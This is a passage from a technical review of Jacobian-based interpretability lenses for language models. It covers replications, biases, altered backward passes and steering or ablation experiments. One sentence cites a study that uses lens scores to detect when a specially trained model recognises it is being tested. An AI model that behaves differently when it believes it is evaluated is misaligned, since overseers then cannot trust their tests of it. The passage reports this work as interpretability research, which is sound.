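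| Gemma 3 12B | 7.2 / 11.2 | 30.2 / 40.2 | 20.1 / 14.2 | 17.5 / 26.5 | 17.7 / 22.9 | 18.5 / 23.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 12.1 / 22.6 | 22.5 / 17.9 | 30.9 / 14.0 | 12.1 / 34.1 | 26.9 / 19.3 | 20.9 / 21.6 |

The J-lens's advantage has held up best across models on multihop prompts. It did better on them in all five models and, on average, found the intermediate concepts at earlier layers. On the other four tasks, it won seven comparisons, lost twelve and tied one. This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's result, where multihop was one of the families in which the J-lens had the smallest lead. Differences in scoring probably explain some of this, and differences in fitting may too, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that a J-lens's performance depends on the texts and procedure used to build it.

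The paper's own method, iLens, had the best average on four of these five models. It sends the activation through the model's remaining layers but stops attention from bringing in information from other positions, so everything in the readout must come from that one activation. However, the remaining layers still process the activation, so a concept in the readout might be something they computed from it.

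Neel Nanda and two colleagues tried to reproduce the original tests on Qwen 3.6 27B for the review. They fitted the lens on 25 texts and wrote new prompts suited to the model's abilities. Their main measure was the harmonic mean of the hidden concept's rank, which gives most weight to successes. For example, ranks of 1 and 100 have a harmonic mean of about 2. The results varied by family:

- Multilingual and typo replicated.
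- Association scored poorly, but Nanda counts it as a success. The prompts allowed only one correct word, and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones.
- Multihop at first looked weak but effective. However, editing the final answer's direction changed the output more than editing the hidden concept's, perhaps because the questions were too easy.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda suggests experimenter error or the model's weaker abilities as possible reasons.

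Yan and colleagues found the hidden concept on poetry prompts in an open model, Qwen3 8B. It appeared in the top ten at an average of 19.5 layer-position combinations per prompt, compared with 16.6 for multihop prompts and 4.7 for association prompts. But their measure counts hits anywhere in the prompt, and they didn't run the logit lens for comparison.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used true answers as the known concepts. They gave Minerva 7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, prompts containing falsehoods about 25 facts. When the model repeated the falsehood but the true answer still ranked highly in the middle layers, they called the true answer "suppressed". They found slightly more suppressed answers with the J-lens than with the logit lens in every range of layers they compared. This consistency favours the J-lens, but a difference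 this small could easily depend on how the lens was fitted or which facts were chosen.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent experimenter tried to reproduce the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019, and found the opposite. The experimenter rewrote the method to run on an ordinary computer and checked the code. With the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, it gave exactly the logit lens's output. Its derivatives also matched, to within one part in a million, the effects of directly nudging the network. A coding error in the Jacobian is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

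The first J-lens was for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and used 30 texts. On 60 new prompts, the experimenter measured how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the model's top choice for the next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands at early layers and about 5 to 38 at the last two, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43.

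Refitting the J-lens on 150 texts made little difference. Its median ranks at the nine lowest layers, from the lowest upwards, were now 11,184, 12,717, 9,493, 3,596, 4,351, 1,756, 2,035, 457 and 405. They reached single digits only at the last layer, where the logit lens was nearly perfect.

The J-lens should do better on tokens further ahead, because its average includes effects on later positions. The experimenter tested this at layer 9 for the next five tokens. At every distance, the J-lens's log-probability was 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens's, or a probability roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times smaller.

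On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at 22 of 23 layers. At the remaining layer, the J-lens led by one rank, 220 to 221. The gap in log-probability grew from 5.0 nats one token ahead to 7.3 nats five tokens ahead, with about three-quarters of the growth between the first and second tokens. At every distance, the gap was smaller than on GPT-2 small. The experimenter nevertheless took the growth as evidence against the J-lens improving with scale.

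Skipping the start of each fitting text improved the results on GPT-2 small. The early layers' median ranks averaged 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The best of these settings still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 4.5 was not similarly sensitive to skipping positions.

### How common words distort the scores

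GPT-2's last step adds a bonus to each token's score that depends on the token but not on the activation. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bonus correlated at $r = 0.656$ with the logarithm of the token's frequency. The next token in a text is often a common one, such as a comma or "the", so a lens can rank it highly without using any information from the activation.

When the experimenter subtracted the bonus, both lenses did much worse. At layer 0, the logit lens's median rank for the next token went from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's went from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Much of the logit lens's apparent success at that layer had come from word frequency. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

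Another variant shows how misleading ranks alone can be. When only the largest 1% of its matrix entries were kept, the J-lens beat the logit lens on rank at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this sparse lens produced only nine different top words, all of them fillers. Most of the remaining entries traced back to two coordinates known to take extreme values in GPT-2.

Such biases aren't unique to GPT-2. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists a preference for certain tokens among the logit lens's known faults. This preference affects tests with hidden concepts less, because a word like "Mars" is much rarer than "the". But some hidden concepts, such as small numbers and everyday words, are common enough to be favored, so comparisons should ideally use hidden concepts with similar frequencies.

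### Whether next-word accuracy is the right yardstick

The obvious defence of the J-lens is that the GPT-2 experiments measured the wrong thing. A lens that shows "France" halfway through the champagne prompt scores worse on a next-word test because the model's next word is "Paris". In Gurnee and colleagues' own comparison, the J-lens was also the worst at predicting the next token, but it was the best at recovering hidden concepts. They regard its poor predictions as a strength. The main GPT-2 result is therefore consistent with part of the original paper and doesn't refute its claim about hidden concepts.

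Yan and colleagues' results on Qwen3 8B also distinguish finding hidden concepts from predicting the next token. Their J-lens often ranked hidden concepts in its top ten, but its top word matched the actual next token for less than one layer on average, counting back from the output.

This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the GPT-2 readouts are good. A lens can miss the next word because it shows unspoken content or because it shows noise, and a next-word score can't distinguish these cases. The two abilities also aren't independent, since Yan and colleagues found that removing each position's effect on itself weakened both.

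The test on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens is built from effects on later tokens. But the test compared probabilities, and the J-lens's outputs aren't calibrated as probabilities. The lens also averages over many more than five later positions, and over that range a text's subject may matter more than its exact wording. Ranking the later content words would be a fairer test.

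A separate experiment suggests that GPT-2 medium's Jacobians contain some useful information. A few directions in the J-lens matrix were about ten times as strong as the path that carries the activation through unchanged, which gave grammar and punctuation too much weight. Replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, improved next-word agreement at every layer. Some improvement is to be expected, because a large enough $\lambda$ turns the J-lens into the logit lens. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens alone, so the Jacobian must have contributed something there. The samples were small, and this too was a test of next-word prediction.

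Small size alone can't explain the failure, because the J-lens had six wins on Qwen3.5 0.8B, which is only a little more than twice as large as GPT-2 medium. The Qwen model is, however, seven years newer and from a different family. GPT-2 is also an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, which Belrose and colleagues found to work reasonably well on it. Among the larger models in the comparison by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, the J-lens's results don't improve steadily with size. It won four of five tasks on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model but only three on the 27-billion-parameter one, where its average fell slightly below the logit lens's.

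The evidence so far is that the J-lens is a poor next-word predictor on GPT-2. Whether it can find unspoken concepts there is unknown, but could be settled by testing it only on questions that GPT-2 answers correctly.

### What a hit rate leaves out

The recovery tests give credit when an expected concept appears and don't penalize anything else on the list. The top ten words at each of 60 layers make 600 entries, and the test checks only whether one particular word is among them. A lens could list every hidden concept even if the other entries had nothing to do with the model's computation. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance has to work out which entries reflect that computation.

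Some hits may also come from association. A lens might return "France" simply because the prompt mentions champagne, just as Sonnet 4.5's readout included "whale" after the word "shark". Comparing the prompt with one that mentions champagne but doesn't require its country of origin would help to distinguish association from reasoning. If "France" appeared equally often in both, its appearance in the original wouldn't be evidence of a reasoning step. Gong and colleagues ran a partial control of this kind by substituting an activation from a matched prompt that had a different hidden phrase.

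Scoring well is even easier on arithmetic prompts, because a top-ten list that contained all ten digits would include every single-digit answer. This may have affected the results that Banayeeanzade and colleagues report for Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and reads the model's response. On order of operations, Patchscopes scored 61.9%, 62.0% and 62.0% on three Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Such similar scores across different models suggest that many of the hits come from something other than the activation, perhaps a general tendency to return numbers.

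False positives matter most when the concept is rare. Suppose a lens shows "fraud" in 80% of the passages where a model represents fraud and in 5% of the passages where it doesn't. If the model represents fraud in 100 of 10,000 passages, the lens shows "fraud" correctly in 80 passages and wrongly in 495, so it is right only 14% of the time it shows the word. The recovery tests estimate the 80% rate but not the 5% rate.

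In the review, Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives, some from errors in the method and others from people misreading its output, and asks for data on how often this happens. Some narrower tests do measure false positives. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used J-lens scores to predict when a specially trained model would signal that it was being tested. The median AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.53 or 0.72, depending on the word list.

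## Experiments that change the backward pass

A lens can miss a hidden concept because the model doesn't represent it or because the lens's derivatives describe the model badly, and researchers can't tell which from a recovery score. They can learn more by keeping the model and prompts fixed and changing only how they compute the derivatives, because any change in the readouts must then come from the lens.

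### Variants in the original paper

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues refitted the J-lens for Sonnet 4.5 in several ways and repeated their tests on hidden concepts. One version counted only a token's effect on the output at its own position, with attention between positions switched off, and another counted only a token's effects on later positions.

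They also tried freezing the attention patterns. A nudge to an activation can change both what an attention head copies from a position and how strongly the head attends there. Suppose a head copies the number 4 from some position with a weight of 0.5, and a nudge raises the number by 0.1 and the weight by 0.02. The ordinary derivative counts both effects, which gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.13. With the pattern frozen, only the first effect remains, 0.05.

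A few Jacobians are much larger than the rest, so the researchers also tried medians in place of averages. None of these choices changed the scores much. Plain averages were slightly better at finding hidden concepts, and freezing attention sometimes produced directions whose removal changed the model's output more.

The single-token versions barely beat the logit lens on these tests, so *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* concludes that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from later tokens. It also notes that, according to Gurnee and colleagues, the single-token version still looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers, an advantage that tests can't detect if they count a hit at any layer.

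That caveat may help explain why Yan and colleagues found a much smaller role for later tokens on Qwen3 8B. They counted every layer and position where the concept appeared, so a lens that finds it early scores higher. The two results also come from different models, and nobody has run both measures on the same one.

According to the review, fitting a lens on 10 texts works almost as well as fitting it on 1,000, and even a single text gives a respectable lens. One text of 128 tokens already contains thousands of pairs of positions, which helps explain why a method that relies on averaging over contexts needs so few texts. Needing few texts is useful for very large models. Neel Nanda and his colleagues fitted a lens to Qwen3.5 397B from four texts in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs, and it did reasonably well on their tests, although they checked it only lightly.

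### How errors build up

All these versions use ordinary derivatives, which are accurate only for small changes, but a lens multiplies them by a whole activation. This makes no difference for the parts of a network that only multiply by fixed weights and add. But normalisation steps and gated MLPs (where one value scales another) are nonlinear, so the product can be far from the layer's true output.

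The errors can compound because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of successive layers together. If every layer inflated an effect by 5%, the effect would look 1.6 times its true size after 10 layers and 7 times after 40. This is only an illustration, since real errors point in many directions and partly cancel. Early layers should suffer most, because their derivatives pass through nearly the whole network. The R-lens's developers suspected that this was why the J-lens's early readouts are so noisy.

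### Patching and relevance

Their solution came from research on a different task, finding the activations that matter to an answer. The most direct method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the champagne prompt and on a similar prompt about the country where sushi originated, copies one activation from the sushi run into the champagne run, and checks whether "Tokyo" becomes more likely. Each activation needs its own run, so testing 10 positions at 60 layers takes 600 runs.

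Attribution patching estimates all 600 effects from one backward pass. If $g$ is the gradient of the score for "Tokyo" in the champagne run, then

$$\text{effect} \approx (h_{\text{sushi}} - h_{\text{champagne}}) \cdot g$$

This estimate can be poor because the difference between two prompts is usually too large for a derivative to give an accurate approximation. A variant called relevance patching (RelP) replaces $g$ with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with an output score and divides it among the numbers that produced it, layer by layer, with rules meant to keep the total the same. In practice, the software treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, which adds almost no computation.

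The R-lens applies the same idea to the J-lens. It changes three operations:

- The LN-rule holds the normaliser constant. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). Lengthening the vector wouldn't change that result, so the ordinary derivative multiplied by the vector gives (0, 0). With the 5 held constant, the product is (0.6, 0.8), which is correct.
- The identity-rule holds the gate inside the Swish function constant. At $x = -2$, the gate is 0.119 and the output is −0.238. The ordinary derivative is −0.091, and multiplying it by −2 gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. With the gate constant, 0.119 × (−2) gives −0.238.
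- The half-rule splits the credit where a gated MLP multiplies two numbers. If they are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but the ordinary derivatives are 3 and 2, so the products add up to 12. Halving both derivatives gives 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 6.

Golden's exact mappings, described earlier, also froze normalisers and gates, but they froze attention as well, and each applied to a single input. The R-lens leaves attention unchanged and, like the J-lens, averages derivatives over many texts. Because it applies these averages to an activation from a different text, the R-lens doesn't reproduce the model's output exactly, although the three calculations might suggest that it does.

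*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the public release of the fitted lenses, contains a J-lens and an R-lens for each of eight models. Both lenses for a model use the same 25 texts, target layer and skipped positions. The altered rules don't affect the forward pass, so the activations are also identical, and the two lenses differ only in their derivatives.

Mixture-of-experts models need further changes. Each layer in these models has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The R-lens applies its rules inside every expert and treats the router's weights as constants. Some models also have a shared expert that is always active. For two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, the R-lens developers weighted this expert four times as strongly as usual in the backward pass. LRP doesn't require this factor; the developers tried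 several settings and kept the ones that gave the best readouts. For Qwen3.5 122B, the released R-lens uses only the three basic rules.

### What the R-lens recovers

The developers tested both lenses on all the task families from the original paper except arithmetic. On the factual and multilingual sets, they kept only questions the model could answer. They measured how often the hidden concept was in the top ten at each layer and averaged over layers, so a lens scored higher if it showed the concept at an earlier layer.

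The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. On every other model it scored higher, both over the first half of the layers and over all layers. Its lead grew with model size and was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active for any one token.

This pattern fits the idea that errors build up across layers, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gained the most, has 43 layers, while the much smaller Qwen3.6 27B has 64. DeepSeek's gain is also the hardest to attribute to the LRP rules. Its unusual residual stream required an additional frozen component, and its R-lens used the tuned factor of four while its J-lens followed the standard recipe. The other models provide cleaner evidence, as do Gong and colleagues' tests, in which Concept Lens found more hidden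 phrases with an R-lens than with a J-lens.

Individual prompts show how much earlier a concept can appear. The layer numbers here count from the bottom of the network.

| Text at the position read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about the capital of its country of origin | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", in "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
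| "aganst", a misspelling | against | Ranked first at layer 4 | Never found |
| "Verona" | Italy | Ranked first around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000th |

Most concepts that the R-lens finds in early layers appear in the J-lens at later layers, so the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation from layer to layer. Cases like Verona are exceptions. In another, a prompt briefly mentioned Albert Einstein, and "physicists" was in the R-lens's top ten at about layers 6 to 17 but never in the J-lens's.

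To test whether models use what the R-lens shows, the developers removed the R-lens direction for the hidden concept from the activations on 30 two-step questions. They edited only the second-to-last token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them, and repeated this with the J-lens and logit lens directions. Each model answered each question eight times before and after the edit, and GPT-5.4 nano graded the answers. Removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the others on nearly all models. The exceptions were the two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers.

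This is better evidence than the recovery scores, because a lens can't make a model answer worse just by ranking a word highly. A comparison with R-lens directions for unrelated words would make the evidence stronger, because a direction can do more damage if it contains more of the concept or if it overlaps with other things the model needs at that position.

### Whether the early noise came from the lens

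Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-lens's early readouts are noisy because early layers contain little that the model could put into words, or because the lens can't read what is there. The R-lens's developers consider this settled. They argue that the content must be there because the R-lens works in those layers.

They are right for some content. The same activations gave fragments such as "euw" and "zinho" with one set of derivatives and "against" with the other. Even where the R-lens's early readouts give little information about the task, they are recognisably related to the text; for example, "fifth" appears at the word "fourth". On most models, removing the R-lens directions from the first half of the layers made the answers worse.

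But the original claim was that early layers lack content that the model can report and use flexibly. Reading "fifth" at the word "fourth" could reflect a simple association between words. So could reading "Japan" at "sushi", since two layers leave little room for working out what the question asks. Reading at "sushi" in a sentence unrelated to its origin would show whether the question matters. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with blended countries also found a change at around layer 38 of 100 without using a lens. Early layers could well hold readable facts about the current word while the concepts that later layers share take longer to form.

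The developers also trained probes to tell ten related concepts apart, such as ten famous athletes, and recorded the first layer at which the probes were at least 99% accurate. The R-lens's first hits came much closer to that layer than the J-lens's. For landmarks, they came before it, so the probes don't set a strict limit, and the developers don't rely on them much. A probe might also tell athletes apart by their names alone, without any information about their sports.

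The apparent stages of processing also depend on the backward pass. On Qwen3.6 27B, the developers compared how the lens directions for different words are arranged at each layer. The layers fell into four or five groups with the J-lens and two or three with the R-lens, so some of the boundaries between stages may be artifacts of the J-lens.

A useful check would be to fit an R-lens to a model whose lower layers have random weights. Guided Backpropagation, which also alters the backward pass, produced convincing pictures even from randomised networks. At layer 2, the residual stream still consists largely of the input token's vector, so a lens might return related words without using anything the model has computed. If "Japan" still appeared for "sushi" after randomisation, the early readout would reflect the word itself rather than the model's processing of it.

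### The J++-lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, go further by changing which derivatives count. The J-lens gives every source position in its texts equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy gradients. Yan and colleagues had addressed a similar problem by keeping only the largest Jacobians. For the J++-lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey instead evaluate groups of Jacobians by the quality of their readouts.

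*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the procedure. At each layer, an algorithm called k-means sorts the activations into eight clusters, and averaging the Jacobians within each cluster gives eight matrices, $J_{\ell,1}$ to $J_{\ell,8}$. The lens is a weighted sum of them:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The fitting procedure sets the weights using labelled tasks with a known hidden step. For example, one prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that the lens shows "heart". The procedure uses only questions that the model answers correctly. The Jacobians come from the R-lens's altered backward pass. The clusters are used only during fitting, so reading an activation still takes one matrix per layer.

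The weights can be negative. Suppose there are two clusters of equal size. The first cluster's matrix gives "heart" a score of 2 and the fragment "zinho" a score of 1, while the second gives them 0 and 2. With an ordinary average, "heart" scores 1 and "zinho" scores 1.5. With weights of 1 and −0.5, "heart" scores 2 and "zinho" scores 0. In practice, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts.

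In their tests, the J++-lens found hidden steps more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, though they ask readers to treat the note as preliminary. Since the R-lens has the same altered backward pass, the J++-lens's advantage over it must come from the weighted clusters or from another addition, a filter that removes spurious words from the finished readout. If the scores were computed after filtering, the filter could raise them without improving the matrix. For example, if the filter deletes three words ranked above a hidden concept in twelfth place, the concept moves up to ninth and counts as a top-ten hit.

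### The cost of fitting a lens to expected answers

The tuned lens, whose training rewards the model's final answer, shows how training a lens toward a target can go wrong. The J++-lens has a better target for finding hidden steps, because its training rewards the hidden step itself. It also has little capacity to memorise. It fits only eight weights per layer, or 512 for a model with 64 layers, which is too few for it to learn to output "heart" whenever a question is about blood. A tuned lens for Qwen3.6 27B would need more than 26 million weights for a single layer.

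The lens can still become better at some kinds of content than others. If the labelled tasks mostly ask about facts, a cluster that helps with facts gets a high weight, and one that helps only with tone or code structure may get none. The lens would then score well on new factual questions but miss other things more often than before. Tests on the same kind of task can't reveal this. Testing the lens on backdoored models is more informative, because the labelled tasks had nothing to do with backdoors. mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for such lenses, which could also help if developers don't use its tasks for fitting.

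Fitting also makes failures harder to interpret. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the J-lens's failures can reveal something about the model's architecture because the lens has no decoding target. When a J++-lens shows nothing, the relevant cluster may have lost its weight during fitting because it didn't help with questions about hearts and capitals.

Filtering out strange words carries a similar risk, because they sometimes matter. In readouts of English text from Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and his colleagues kept seeing Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens tended to appear on ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and lines of verse without context. In the verse, "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The finding is preliminary, but a filter based on what researchers expect to see could have hidden it.

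### Whether an altered derivative still measures an effect

An ordinary derivative measures how the output responds to a small change in the activation. The R-lens's coefficients describe a substitute network whose normalisers and gates stay fixed when the activation changes, although the real ones respond. The half-rule example shows the difference using two numbers, 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

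| Change | True effect | Ordinary derivative | Half-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first number by 10% | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Raise both by 10% | +1.26 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Set the first number to zero | −6 | −6 | −3 |
| Set both to zero | −6 | −12 | −6 |

The half-rule gets only the last row right. It divides up the existing output, so it is accurate when everything that produced the output is removed together. For small changes, it gives half the true effect. The R-lens and the J-lens therefore compute different quantities, and the R-lens is not simply a more accurate J-lens. The J++-lens is even further from a measured effect. Once some of its weights are negative, it is no longer an average over any set of contexts.

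A method can still find a good direction while getting the size of its effect wrong. A lens mostly ranks words, so an error that shrinks all the scores equally does no harm. Freezing parts of the network might even help. If the J-lens shows hidden steps because tiny changes to an activation don't trigger later inferences, as the review argues, then freezing the gates should block more of those inferences and let the lens show more of the activation's own content. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that freezing attention, another nonlinear part of the network, sometimes gave directions with larger effects.

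The causal evidence for the R-lens therefore comes from the 30-question ablation test, not from the lens's derivation. The J-lens needs such tests almost as much, because its derivatives are genuine but averaged over other texts.

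## Experiments that edit the model's state along lens directions

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept that appears in a readout by changing that concept in the model's state, letting the remaining layers run as usual, and seeing whether the output changes. The R-lens developers removed hidden concepts in this way on 30 questions. Most other experiments of this kind use the J-lens and come from the paper that introduced it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

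### Three kinds of edit

All three edits use J-lens vectors, the directions that the lens assigns to words. Steering adds a multiple of a word's vector to the activation, so $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes the activation's component along the vector. A coordinate swap exchanges the activation's coordinates along two words' vectors and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

For a swap, let the matrix $V$ have the two words' vectors as its columns. Multiplying the activation by the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives two coordinates, $c$, which measure how much of each vector the activation contains. If $\sigma$ exchanges the coordinates, the edited activation is

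$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

In the sun and moon model, the vector for "moon" is (1, 0) and the vector for "sun" is (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) therefore contains three units of "moon" and one of "sun", and swapping the two amounts turns it into (1, 3).

| Edit | New activation | Sun | Moon | Top word in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 | moon |
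| Steering: add three units of "sun" | (3, 4) | 4 | 3 | sun |
| Ablation: remove "moon" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | sun |
| Swap "sun" and "moon" | (1, 3) | 3 | 1 | sun |

The change in the lens's top word follows from the algebra, but the model's output also depends on the context. In the toy model's first context, the output is already "sun" before the swap, which only increases its lead from 1 to 3. In the second context, the swap changes the output from "moon" to "sun".

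Real J-lens vectors overlap, so an edit to one word usually changes the scores of others. With the vectors used earlier for "spider" (1, 0) and "spiders" (0.96, −0.28), removing "spider" from the activation (3, 1) lowers the score for "spiders" from 2.6 to −0.28. The vectors also only approximate the model's own concept directions. Neel Nanda points out in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that ablation may therefore remove only part of a concept, and that steering more strongly to compensate also adds more of the approximation error.

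### Changing what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. "Soccer" ranked highly in the readout just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" with "Rugby" at every token position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, and the swaps reliably moved the replacements towards the top.

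*J-Space* also reports an experiment with concepts that the model had no reason to mention. The prompt told the model that a researcher injects a "thought" about a word into its activations on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of the reply, in which the model claims to have detected a thought, and recorded which word came next. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant", which was also near the top of the readout at a comma in the user's message. When they added the vector for "lightning" throughout that message, the model named lightning.

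Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. The injection didn't cause it to say "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the vector wasn't simply making the model say the word at every opportunity. But because the reply already claimed a detection, this shows that the model can name an injected concept but not that it can tell whether one was injected.

A direction outside the J-space might produce the same reports. To test this, the researchers split each of the concept vectors described earlier into its J-space component, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same length, repeated the category experiment with each, and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

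| Directions swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space components of concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainders of concept vectors | 5% |

A component with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the whole vector's length, so scaling both components to equal length stretched it nearly four times as much as the remainder. The table therefore compares how effective the directions are at equal strength, not how much each contributes in an unedited activation. Scaling can't explain the whole difference, however, because the remainder produced few reports in the injection experiment even at several times the strength.

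The remainder might also work indirectly, if later layers use it to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. Clamping the concept's J-lens coordinates prevents this by resetting them to their unedited values at every layer and position. With clamping, the remainder's effect fell to zero in the category experiment and nearly to zero in the injection experiment.

### The circularity objection

The lens selects each vector for its average effect on whether a word appears later, so it is not surprising that adding the "lightning" vector makes the model more likely to say "lightning". The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, an essay by a consciousness researcher, extends this objection to most of the paper. Researchers who define a set of representations by their influence on output will find that later layers use them, and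 can then call this "broadcast".

The philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors make a narrower version of the point in their invited commentary. Most of them work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI. They say that J-lens vectors could have unusually wide influence because of how the lens selects them, even if they have little else in common. But they don't think this makes the findings trivial, because nobody could have predicted the full set of effects from the lens's definition.

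This objection applies most strongly to the reporting experiments. The 88% success rate is for lens vectors, which are chosen for their effect on the same words the experiments count. The result of the clamp is also nearly guaranteed, because in the last layers a word's J-lens vector is almost the same as its row in the unembedding matrix. Holding the word's coordinate fixed there nearly fixes its score, so the remainder can hardly make the model say the word.

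### Edits to an unspoken step

An edit is a less circular test when the word it is expected to produce differs from the word that defines the vector. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant" in the model's state, it answered 6. The lens defines the "ant" vector by its effect on the word "ant", which doesn't guarantee an effect on "6".

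They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, replacing each hidden concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice on 54% of questions for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions worked substantially less often.

Other swaps changed plans and decisions:

- **Poetry.** After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "coming fight". With "fight" swapped for "light", it wrote "morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.
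- **Translation.** Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese for "big". The researchers swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", and it answered with the Chinese for "long".
- **Bandit task.** The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt then described the latest outcome as making it happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching its choice. The lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging these directions between the two versions reversed both choices.

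The vectors' effect on their own words can't easily explain the bandit result, because the model answered only with the letter A or B. Nanda says he has no good alternative explanation.

The researchers also checked whether the effect depended specifically on J-lens vectors. For each hidden concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space component of the resulting vector typically accounted for 10–15% of its variance. On 90 questions, swapping that component changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared with 60% for plain J-lens vectors and 28% for the rest of the vector. When the researchers clamped the hidden concept's J-space coordinates, swapping the rest of the vector worked only 6% of the time. The clamp covered words connected with the hidden concept, but success was measured on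 a different word, so the clamp did not itself guarantee the drop, whereas the method nearly did in the reporting experiments.

If many later computations use the same vector, one swap should change the answers to many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 question types, the intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They were more likely to succeed when the original concept's vector was strongly present before the edit. The poor results for numbers could mean that the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or that the vectors for number words don't match its own representation of numbers.

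A test with arithmetic did show intermediate steps in order. On "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the top-ranked item in Opus 4.5's readout was 21 at about layer 71 of 100, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. When the researchers patched activations, each step affected the calculation at the depth where the lens had shown it. They found the same order using concept vectors made from average differences in activations, which Nanda considers good evidence that the lens didn't create the order.

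### Other explanations and open models

A successful swap doesn't prove that the model first works out France and then looks up its capital. Nanda considers two simpler possibilities for the champagne prompt. One is the "Frenchness" explanation mentioned earlier. The other is that the vectors for France and Paris point in similar directions, so editing France also weakly edits Paris.

Under either explanation, swapping the hidden concept and swapping the answer should take effect at about the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, swapping the hidden concept took effect about 17% earlier, and in the middle layers it changed the output more than swapping the answer did. Nanda takes this as strong evidence against both explanations. The comparison used only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't explain the 30% of questions on which the swap failed.

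The evidence from open models is weaker. The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B had mixed results. Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept, as the simpler explanations predict. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer involved pairs such as France and Paris that really are related in this way. The category swap had a weak positive effect.

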